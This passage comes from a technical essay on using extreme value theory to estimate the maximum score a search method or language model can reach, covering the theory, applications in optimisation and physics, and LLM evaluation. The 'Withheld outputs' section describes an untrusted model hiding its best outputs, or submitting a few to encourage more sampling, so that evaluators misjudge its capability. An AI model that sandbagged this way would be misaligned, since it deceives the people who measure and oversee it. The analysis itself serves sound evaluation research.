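$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2,$$

and the endpoint is 98.

The same idea works when the gains shrink at another steady rate. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the average best scores at three sample sizes, each double the last, the endpoint is

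$$\frac{z_1z_3-z_2^2}{z_1+z_3-2z_2}=\frac{90\times 96-94^2}{90+96-2\times 94}=98.$$

This formula needs accurate averages, but a single search gives only one best score for its full budget. The estimate would be 106 if the third figure were 97 instead of 96, and 95.3 if it were 95. Fitting a curve to many high scores is therefore better, but it requires knowing what kind of curve to expect.

### The three families

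The central limit theorem explains why averages of many samples tend to follow a bell curve. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is its counterpart for the best of many samples. If we repeatedly draw $n$ samples and record the best score each time, the recorded scores form a distribution. As $n$ grows, these scores rise and their spread may change, but after suitable shifting and rescaling, their distribution often settles into a fixed shape. The theorem shows that this shape must belong to one of three families.

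More exactly, let $M_n$ be the best of $n$ independent samples from the same distribution. Suppose that for some numbers $a_n>0$ and $b_n$, the rescaled best score $(M_n-b_n)/a_n$ has a limiting distribution that isn't concentrated on a single value. Then one can choose $a_n$ and $b_n$ so that

$$P\left(\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le z\right)\;\to\; \exp\left\{-(1+\xi z)^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

wherever $1+\xi z$ is positive. The right-hand side is the generalised extreme value distribution. When $\xi=0$, it becomes $\exp(-e^{-z})$.

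The shape parameter, $\xi$, describes how quickly high scores become rare:

- If $\xi>0$ (the Fréchet family), very high scores are fairly common and there is no highest one.
- If $\xi=0$ (the Gumbel family), high scores become rare much faster. The bell curve belongs here, and it has no highest value either.
- If $\xi<0$ (the Weibull family), the scores have a finite endpoint.

In the long run, each doubling of the number of samples gains $2^{\xi}$ times as much as the one before. In the example, each gain is half the previous one, so $\xi=-1$. According to Masuyama and colleagues, the theorem covers almost all the continuous distributions that statisticians commonly use.

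### From shape to endpoint

When $\xi$ is negative, $1+\xi z$ falls to zero at $z=-1/\xi$, and the best score can't go any higher. If the fitted distribution has location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, the endpoint in the original units is

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\xi}.$$

For the best of 400 samples in the example, $\mu=96$, $\sigma=2$ and $\xi=-1$, which again gives a best reachable score of 98. The same three numbers give the chance that the best of 400 samples exceeds any given score. For instance, it is above 97 about 39% of the time.

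We should expect a negative shape $\xi$ when the score changes smoothly near its peak. Suppose a machine has $d$ dials, and the score near its peak falls with the square of the distance from the best setting. The settings that score within $\varepsilon$ points of the peak then fill a region with width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. A random setting lands in that region with probability proportional to its volume, so $\xi = -2/d$. With two dials $\xi$ is $-1$, and with eight it is $-0.25$. *SCORE* (2026) uses a similar condition to justify a Weibull fit that estimates the highest value of a quantity control engineers use to test whether a system is stable.

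Another method fits a distribution to every score above a high threshold instead of only the best score of each batch. The scores above the threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same $\xi$. When $\xi$ is negative, *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) gives the distribution's endpoint as the threshold minus $\lambda/\xi$, where $\lambda$ is the scale. In the example, about one sample in 100 scores above 90, and those scores spread evenly from 90 to 98. An even spread means that $\xi$ is $-1$ and $\lambda$ is 8, so the endpoint is $90+8=98$.

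### Estimating the shortest tour

People used these methods on optimisation problems long before language models. *A Search Model for Evaluating Combinatorially Explosive Problems* (McRoberts, 1971) used the Weibull distribution to estimate the limits of problems such as factory layout, and to decide whether a search should continue. *A Statistical Approach to the TSP* (Golden, 1976) derived estimates of the length of the shortest travelling salesman tour. *Procedures for Estimating Optimal Solution Values for Large Combinatorial Problems* (Dannenbring, 1977) tested several ways to estimate an optimum on the problem of ordering jobs that pass through a series of machines.

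The argument for tours starts from local search, which improves a random tour until no small change makes it shorter. The final tour is the shortest of the many that the run examined, so one can treat its length as the minimum of a large sample. The lengths from many runs should then roughly follow a Weibull distribution. In the form for minimums, the chance that a run ends at length $z$ or below is

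$$F(z)=1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{z-a}{b}\right)^{c}\right],$$

where $a$ is the endpoint, $b$ is the scale and $c=-1/\xi$. For any fixed $a$, taking logarithms twice turns this formula into a straight line. Golden tried different values of $a$ and kept the one for which the data lay closest to a line.

Golden and Alt (1979), in *Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems*, added a confidence interval. A single run ends above $a+b$ with probability $1/e$, or about 37%. All $N$ runs do so with probability $e^{-N}$. Otherwise the shortest tour found, $z_{\min}$, is within $b$ of the endpoint, so

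$$P\left(z_{\min}-b\le a\le z_{\min}\right)=1-e^{-N}.$$

Suppose the shortest of 20 tours is 1,020 km and $b$ is 60 km. The interval then runs from 960 to 1,020 km, with a confidence level of 99.9999998%. The level is so high partly because the interval is wide enough that 63% of all runs end within $b$ of the endpoint. The formula also treats $b$ as known, but in practice we have to estimate it from the same runs.

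Los and Lardinois (1981), in *Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems*, let the user choose the confidence level by replacing $b$ with $b/T$, which changes the level to $1-\exp(-N/T^{c})$. For the same 20 tours, with $c=2$ and a level of 95%, $T$ is about 2.6 and the interval shrinks to 997–1,020 km.

They also deleted repeated local optima before fitting the curve, because the theorem assumes independent samples and they thought identical results amounted to one sample counted more than once. They argued that the approach works best with search methods of intermediate power, presumably because a very strong method keeps returning the same few solutions and leaves little data to fit.

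In *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization* (1985), Derigs tested such bounds on the travelling salesman problem and the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities at sites to minimise the cost of moving goods between them. Derigs found the bounds highly useful for quadratic assignment, where simple formulas did about as well as maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method. Derigs also discussed using the bounds in branch and bound, an exact method that splits a problem into parts and discards any part that can't contain a better solution. Statistical bounds could save a lot of time there, but a search that uses them to discard parts no longer proves that its answer is optimal.

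Akyüz, Öncan and Altınel (2009), in *The Multi-commodity Capacitated Multi-facility Weber Problem*, later computed Golden and Alt's intervals for 30 problems about where to build facilities. All but one of the roughly 300 intervals that passed their statistical checks contained the benchmark, though the average width was between 22% and 31%. The benchmark was the best result from 40,000 runs of the same two search methods used for the intervals, so this tested how well the intervals estimated what those methods could reach.

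Carling and Meng (2015) ran a stronger test in *Confidence in heuristic solutions?*, using 40 location problems with known optima. They found that statistical bounds were reliable, and much more efficient than proved bounds, when the sampled solutions were close to the optimum. Nobody can check that condition directly on a new problem, because the optimum is unknown.

### How slowly the gap closes

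The shape parameter also determines how much more sampling it takes to get closer to the endpoint. Masuyama and colleagues prove that when the endpoint $x^*$ is finite and $\xi$ is negative, the expected relative gap after $n$ trials is

$$E\left[\frac{x^*-M_n}{x^*}\right]=L(n)\,n^{\xi},$$

where $L(n)$ changes more slowly than any power of $n$. Halving the gap therefore takes about $2^{-1/\xi}$ times as many samples in total.

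| $\xi$ | Total samples to halve the gap | Total samples to cut it to an eighth |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times as many | 8 times as many |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 64 times |
| −0.25 | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | about a billion times |

In the running example, the expected gap is 2 points after 400 samples. With $\xi=-1$, it falls to 1 point after 800. If $\xi$ were $-0.25$, reducing the gap to 1 point would take 6,400 samples, and reducing it to half a point would take 102,400.

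Masuyama and colleagues tested the law by running six multi-start methods on 100 random travelling salesman problems with 1,000 cities each, collecting a million local optima per method for each problem. The gaps shrank roughly as a power of the number of trials. On five problems with more than 10,000 cities, restarting from random tours left a gap above 1% after a million trials. A stronger method, which makes random changes to its best tour and searches again from there, reduced the gap to below 0.5% in every case and below 0.1% in some, but its progress eventually slowed to a power law at best.

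The time needed to close the gap is hard to predict because small errors in $\xi$ change the prediction a lot. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard result for the maximum likelihood estimate of $\xi$ from $k$ samples above a threshold. When $\xi$ is above $-0.5$ and $k$ is large, the standard error is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. If $\xi$ is $-0.25$ and 100 samples exceed the threshold, the standard error is 0.075, and a 95% interval runs from about $-0.40$ to $-0.10$. Halving the gap takes about 6 times as many samples at the lower end of that interval and more than 800 times as many at the upper end.

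### The minimum thrust of a particle collision

A recent physics problem shows how an endpoint estimate works alongside other evidence. Thrust measures how closely the particles from a collision follow a single line. It is 1 when they all do, and falls towards ½ when very many particles fly off evenly in all directions. In *A thrust to trust minimum thrust*, Cacciari (2025) looked for the lowest possible thrust for $N$ particles, or equivalently the highest $\tau=1-\text{thrust}$, and asked whether the largest value found was the true maximum.

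Mathematicians already knew the exact maximum for three and four particles, and Cacciari derived it for five. Finding it for six or more required randomised search programs, usually run hundreds of times. With six particles, 42 of 100 runs reached the same highest value, which Cacciari concluded was very likely the true maximum. When few or no runs repeated the highest value, Cacciari fitted a Weibull distribution to the results.

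| Particles | Highest $\tau$ found | Runs that reached it | Fitted endpoint | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.483429 | 12 of 500 | 0.48361 | 0.483678 |
| 13 | 0.489876 | 1 of 500 | 0.48984 | 0.489926 |
| 15 | 0.492547 | 1 of 500 | 0.49260 | 0.492825 |
| 20 | 0.494043 | 1 of 100 | 0.49410 | 0.494321 |

For 15 and 20 particles, the fitted endpoint, which estimates the true maximum, is slightly higher than the best score from any run. For 13 particles, it is lower than a score one run reached, which is impossible for the true maximum, but the difference is well within the fit's margin of error. The upper bounds in the last column come from a Bayesian analysis that rules out such endpoints from the start.

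The case of nine particles is harder to interpret. Two different search programs each reached the same highest value at least 11 times in 500 runs, which suggests that this value is the maximum. But the fitted endpoint is higher, and Cacciari leaves open whether a higher value exists. Deleting repeated results, as Los and Lardinois did, would have removed the main evidence that the searches had reached the maximum.

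An earlier study with other search programs had reached 0.486 for 14 particles, while Cacciari's reached 0.4909. The earlier study's researchers had rightly warned that their values might be only lower bounds.

### Forecasting a larger budget

Extreme value methods are more reliable when they forecast what the same generator will do with more samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used them in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a small safety test would miss. A prompt may get a harmful answer only once in many thousands of attempts, but a public model receives billions of prompts, and some will be far more likely to get one than any prompt in the test.

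For each test prompt, they measured the probability $p$ that the model would give a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and converted it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score was, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. If the most effective of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer 0.0045% of the time and the most effective of 1,000 gets one 0.67% of the time, the line predicts about 8% for the most effective of 10,000.

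A straight line corresponds to $\xi=0$, so the method doesn't estimate an endpoint for the score. It doesn't need one, because a probability can't exceed 1.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader test of forecasts for the most effective prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Forecasts from the ten highest scores depend heavily on which prompts happen to produce them, and a small test may miss the most dangerous part of the distribution entirely.

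*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) applies the same idea to the best reward among many answers to one prompt. It assumes that the highest rewards follow the upper part of a bell curve, and uses a small sample of answers to predict the best reward in a much larger one. This assumption matched the rewards in the paper's tests. A bell curve has no endpoint, so the method can forecast the best reward for a given number of answers but can't estimate a maximum that no number of answers could exceed.

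Even a forecast for the same generator needs some assumption about what the samples haven't shown. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows this for success rates on a benchmark. Suppose a model attempts every problem once and solves half of them. It might have a 50% chance on each problem, so two attempts would solve 75%. Or it might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, so two attempts would still solve 50%. Adding more problems with one attempt each can't distinguish these cases. Two attempts per problem would, but the same difficulty would return in a forecast for three or more attempts.

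### Deciding when to stop

A forecast of the next improvement is often enough to decide whether to continue sampling. In the running example, the expected gap is about $800/n$, so one more sample gains about $800/n^2$ points on average. If a point is worth $1,000 and a sample costs $1, sampling pays for itself until $n$ is about 890, when the expected best score is 97.1. This calculation doesn't use the true optimum, so the next sample from this generator is worth the same whether the optimum is 98 or 120.

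More samples can make the result worse when an imperfect reward model, rather than a sound verifier, picks the winner. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied this case in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. The winner is correct only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. As the number of samples grows, the chance of picking a correct answer can approach 1, 0, or a value in between.

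Suppose the scores of correct answers follow one bell curve and those of incorrect answers follow another. Correct answers score higher on average, but incorrect ones vary more. Let $g$ be the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two standard deviations. The incorrect answers then catch up at roughly

$$e^{g^2/2}$$

samples. If correct answers have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, $g$ is 3 and the incorrect answers catch up at about 90 samples. Beyond that point, more samples mostly add incorrect answers with very high scores, and the chance of picking a correct one eventually falls towards zero.

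Yano and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The rule fits two bell curves to all the scores, on the assumption that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops sampling early if the formula predicts that more samples would make the result worse. Their experiments with simulated scores and real reward models agreed with the theory. With a sound verifier, more samples don't make the result worse.

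Extreme value estimates can also help decide which method in a portfolio to run next. In *Heuristic Selection for Stochastic Search Optimization*, Cicirello and Smith (2004) modelled the best results of several scheduling methods during the search and used the models to choose a method for each new attempt. On a hard project-scheduling problem, the combination was competitive with the best known algorithm and improved on the best known solutions to some difficult test cases.

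## When extreme value estimates miss the true optimum

In the running example, the high scores give an estimated endpoint of 98. This is the correct limit for the generator, but the problem's optimum is 120. Even estimating the generator's limit requires independent samples, scores that vary smoothly near the top, and enough high scores to show where the curve ends, if it ends at all. Treating that limit as the optimum also assumes that the generator can reach the optimum.

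### Samples that depend on each other

The theorem behind the method covers independent samples from one fixed distribution. Plain repeated sampling meets this condition because every score comes from the same distribution. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) defines such sampling as $N$ independent draws from one model's responses to one prompt. Changing the prompt or the model halfway through would mix two distributions.

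Evolutionary and agentic searches break the condition by design, because each new output builds on earlier ones. Their recent scores mostly reflect the part of the space they are exploring. In the search for 594 touching spheres on EinsteinArena, a curve fitted to the agents' early scores would probably have predicted a minimum overlap near 0.156, even though an arrangement with no overlap existed.

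Dependence between solutions also makes the stated confidence levels too high. With 20 independent solutions, the interval that Golden and Alt proposed fails to contain the endpoint about two times in a billion. If the 20 are five independent solutions that each appear four times, the probability of failure is $e^{-5}$, or about seven in a thousand.

One remedy is to treat a whole search as a single sample, restart it from scratch many times and fit the curve to the final scores. Masuyama and colleagues justify their independence assumption this way, since each restart begins from a new random solution and ignores everything found before. This is practical for a search that takes little enough compute to run 500 times. An agentic search may take too much compute to run more than once or twice on each problem, and two final scores are far too few to fit the curve.

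### Whole-number scores and repeated outputs

Many scores are counts, such as the number of multiplications in an algorithm. Suppose a million samples include 1,000 algorithms with 52 multiplications, 100 with 51, ten with 50 and one with 49. Each step down is ten times rarer than the one before, so if the pattern continued, about one in ten million samples would have 48. But if it continued indefinitely, enough samples would include an algorithm with no multiplications. The pattern must stop before then, but these counts don't show at what number.

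Larger batches don't solve this, because if the generator can't produce a result below 49, the best result in every large batch is 49. The theorem excludes this case because it requires a limiting distribution that isn't concentrated on a single value.

A smooth score helps because outputs close to the best one score nearly as well, and they are common enough to show where the peak is. The best program or proof may have no such neighbours. Suppose a generator's scores thin out steadily towards 98, but once in a billion samples it writes a program with a different design that scores 105. A million samples have only a 0.1% chance of including that program. Without it, the fit gives a maximum of 98, which is too low even for this generator.

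Language models also produce duplicate outputs. If 30 of a model's 200 best outputs are copies of one that scores 96, keeping the copies pulls the fitted endpoint towards 96, and deleting them lets it rise. Neither choice is clearly right, since the copies may be there because 96 is the optimum or because the model is biased towards that output.

Conventional search programs have a similar problem. Cacciari points out that a few deep local optima could attract many runs and distort the distribution of minimum-thrust results, but ignores this for simplicity. Such distortion may matter for ten particles. Two search programs, run 500 times each, reached the same highest value, 0.485275, the first program five times and the second three times. The estimated endpoint is 0.000085 above that value for the first program and 0.000011 above it for the second. The difference between the estimates is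 small enough to be chance, but the problem has only one maximum. If the searches had already found it, both estimates are too high.

### Too few high scores

The shape parameter, $\xi$, depends on the highest scores, which are also the rarest. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a closely related number for language-model rewards from the $K$ highest scores in a sample. With a small $K$, the estimate uses only scores from the region where the theory is most accurate, but it varies a lot between samples because it uses so few. A large $K$ includes ordinary scores that may follow a different curve.

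Small errors in $\xi$ can move the endpoint a long way. Suppose that a fit to the scores above 90 gives a scale of 2 and a shape of $-0.25$. The endpoint is then

$$90+\frac{2}{0.25}=98.$$

With 100 scores above the threshold, the 95% interval for the shape runs from about $-0.40$ to $-0.10$. If the scale stays at 2, those two shapes put the endpoint at 95 and 110. The search has already found 96, so 95 is impossible, but 110 isn't. (A real fit adjusts the scale along with the shape, which narrows the range somewhat.)

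A rare kind of output can also produce the best scores in a very large sample, even if it looks mediocre in smaller ones. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models a language model's rewards as a mixture of two bell curves and notes that the one with the larger variance determines the highest rewards. Suppose 99% of a model's outputs follow a standard design, with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation of 4. The other 1% use an unusual design, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 8.

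| Samples | Typical best score, standard design | Typical best score, unusual design |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 89 |
| 100 million | 102 | 108 |

After 10,000 samples, nearly all the highest scores come from the standard design. A forecast based on them predicts a best score of about 102 after 100 million samples, when the real figure is about 108. The log already contained about 100 examples of the unusual design, but a fit to the top scores would have left out almost all of them.

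### Scores without a usable endpoint

If $\xi$ is zero or above, the fitted curve usually has no endpoint to estimate. In *Sample, Don't Search*, the best rewards closely follow the Gumbel curve, which has $\xi=0$, once each batch has at least 32 samples. These rewards are a reward model's scores, not verified ones, but verified scores can follow the same curve over the range sampled so far. The fit then implies that the score can rise without limit, even on a problem with a proved ceiling.

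Setting the maximum reward in advance instead of estimating it doesn't help much. The rewards in *Best-of-Tails* can't exceed 1, so the method takes 1 as the endpoint and estimates only how quickly rewards become rare as they approach it. This is reasonable for comparing prompts, but it doesn't show that the model can get close to 1, because the method assumes that it can.

Masuyama and colleagues describe an awkward case in between, where the scores do have a finite endpoint but $\xi$ is still zero. It arises when good solutions become rare faster than any power of the remaining gap. In one version, the share of solutions within a relative gap $\varepsilon$ of the endpoint is

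$$c_0\exp(-\phi/\varepsilon),$$

where $c_0$ and $\phi$ are positive constants. The gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/\log n$, so halving it takes roughly the square of the number of samples. If the gap is 2 points after a thousand samples, it is about 1 point after a million and half a point after a trillion. Over any affordable budget, such a search would look as if it had stopped improving, and a fit would have great difficulty telling its endpoint from no endpoint at all.

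### A limit that belongs to the generator

Masuyama and colleagues point out that even when all those conditions hold and the fit is excellent, the endpoint is sure to equal the true optimum only if the search can reach that optimum from some starting point.

A small example shows how a search can fail this condition. Four customers live at the corners of a rectangle 10 km long and 1 km wide, and the task is to place two warehouses to minimize the total distance from each customer to the nearest warehouse. The best plan puts one warehouse on each short side, for a total of 2 km.

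A common kind of search assigns each customer to the nearest warehouse, moves each warehouse to the best place for its own customers, and repeats. Suppose every run starts with both warehouses at random points on the line through the midpoints of the long sides. One warehouse always gets the two customers on the upper long side, and the other warehouse gets the other two. The customers in each pair are 10 km apart, so the total distance is 20 km, and no further step reduces it. With a single warehouse in the centre, the total would be only slightly longer, at 20.1 km.

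A thousand independent runs would all end at 20 km, and every statistical sign would suggest that 20 km is the minimum. Changing the starting points would reveal the 2 km plan. *Sequential location and allocation* (1993) proves that, in the worst case, a commonly used search method for such problems produces a plan for many facilities that is no better than the best plan with only one.

If a language model gives every possible output some probability, the endpoint of its score distribution may technically be the true optimum of 120. But if the optimal output is too rare to appear in any practical number of samples, the observed scores follow a curve that ends near 98. The fit can only extend that curve, so it estimates the upper limit on scores for the kinds of output the model normally produces.

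Confidence intervals have the same limitation. For minimization problems, *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization* defines a statistical lower bound as a number that the true optimum equals or exceeds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The fit gives that probability for the endpoint, and the probability applies to the optimum only if the two are equal. If the search in the running example were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain 98 and almost none would contain 120. Drawing more samples would narrow the intervals around 98, making the wrong answer look more certain.

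A good fit also doesn't show that the search can reach the optimum. Yepes, Carbonell and González-Vidosa (2010) looked for the cheapest design for a structural concrete vault in *Teoría del valor extremo como criterio de parada en la optimización heurística*. The local optima from their search fit a Weibull distribution, and they conclude that extreme value theory can estimate the global optimum and determine how many runs a search needs. The second conclusion is safer, because the final costs in the warehouse example, with a little noise added, could fit a Weibull curve just as well.

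A new idea changes the distribution of scores and therefore its endpoint. On the sums and differences problem, a fit to many searches like AlphaEvolve's would estimate the best score among sets small enough to list member by member. Gerbicz beat AlphaEvolve's record with a formula that scores far larger sets. A fit to scores from his family of sets might estimate that family's limit accurately, but it would give no information about other kinds of set.

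The search for faster integer multiplication had a similar jump. Savings mostly shrank over the first ten rounds, then a change in round 11 led to a new family of savings. An estimate based on the earlier rounds couldn't have predicted them, because the search couldn't reach them until the change.

### Withheld outputs

An untrusted generator can shift the estimated endpoint while submitting only valid outputs. In the running example, the scores above 90 are spread evenly up to 98. Suppose the model recognises its best outputs and replaces all those scoring above 94 with ordinary ones. The remaining high scores are spread evenly from 90 to 94, and the fit gives an endpoint of 94.

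If a model holds back its high-scoring outputs, nothing in the log looks wrong, because a weaker model that held nothing back could produce the same scores. The model could also hold back most of its high-scoring outputs and submit a few, which would make the curve look longer than it is and encourage someone to pay for more samples. In either case, the fit estimates the best output the model would submit, even if it could produce a better one.

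### Tests on problems with known optima

The natural way to test these estimates is on problems that have already been solved exactly. Carling and Meng did this on 40 $p$-median problems, where the task is to choose $p$ sites that minimize the total distance from customers to their nearest site. They used three search methods: simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum; vertex substitution, which swaps one chosen site for another; and Lagrangian relaxation, the only one of the three that also gives a proved bound. The statistical bounds were reliable if the searches had sampled solutions close to the optimum. Carling and Meng then applied the method to the problem of placing 71 regional delivery points for the Swedish postal service.

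An earlier study gives some idea of how often that condition might fail. *A statistical analysis of simulated annealing applied to the p-median problem* (2000) drew its test problems from the same public library, with between 100 and 900 possible sites, and ran each up to 100 times. Simulated annealing found the optimum on 26 of 40 problems. An estimate of the optimum would have been useful only for the other 14, but the runs alone couldn't show whether the search was slow to reach the optimum or unable to reach it.

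In *Can the global optimum of a combinatorial optimization problem be reliably estimated*, Velasco, Guerrero and Hospitaler (2022) examine whether extreme value theory can provide reliable estimates. Masuyama and colleagues cite the paper for its concerns about reliability. They use the theory to study how fast a search approaches its own limit rather than to estimate optima, so they don't need the reachability condition.

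The many versions of the method have also been hard to compare. In *A unified approach to statistical quality assessment in heuristic combinatorial optimization*, Giddings found that researchers had proposed many ways to judge a search statistically but had no common framework for comparing them. Giddings built a probability model to provide one. It defines a search method's quality by the solutions the method returns, which is the right subject for these statistics because those solutions are all that anyone has sampled.

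Extreme value estimates have given good results on some well-studied problems. Golden and Alt describe the point estimates from their earlier work as accurate. A 2015 thesis, *Optimization heuristic solutions, how good can they be?*, reports that statistical bounds were informative on $p$-median problems, given suitable settings, and outperformed the usual Lagrangian bounds. On quadratic assignment problems, they were comparable with proved bounds. This comparison slightly undervalues the proved bounds because, unlike the statistical ones, they are guaranteed to hold even when they are loose.

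The tests by Masuyama and colleagues on random travelling salesman problems add indirect support, because the gap to the true optimum kept shrinking along a power law. If the search had been heading for a worse limit, the gap would have levelled off above zero. In the running example, the gap to the true optimum of 120 is 24 points after 400 samples, 23 after 800 and 22.5 after 1,600, and it levels off at 22. The limit of the search in the travelling salesman tests therefore seems to have been the optimum or very close to it.

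This reply is strong for problems like these, because decades of work have produced local searches that get close to the optimum from almost any starting point, as the solved cases show. But the solved cases may be unusually easy, since an exact method could solve them. An open problem in mathematics often has no similar solved cases, and the best construction may belong to a family that nobody has thought of searching.

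The table shows when the estimate is worth using, for the generator and for the problem.

| Situation | Limit of this generator | True optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent samples, a smooth score and $\xi$ clearly below zero | Yes | Only with separate evidence that the generator can reach it |
| Many runs of a strong search that has found the optimum on similar solved problems | Yes | Yes, as an estimate without proof |
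| One long evolutionary or agentic search | No, unless someone repeats the whole search many times | No |
| Few distinct scores, or many copies of the same output | Unreliable | No |
| $\xi$ close to zero | No, but a forecast for a somewhat larger budget may work | No |
| Scores from before a new method or formulation | For the old generator only | No |
| A generator that may withhold outputs | Only for what it is willing to submit | No |
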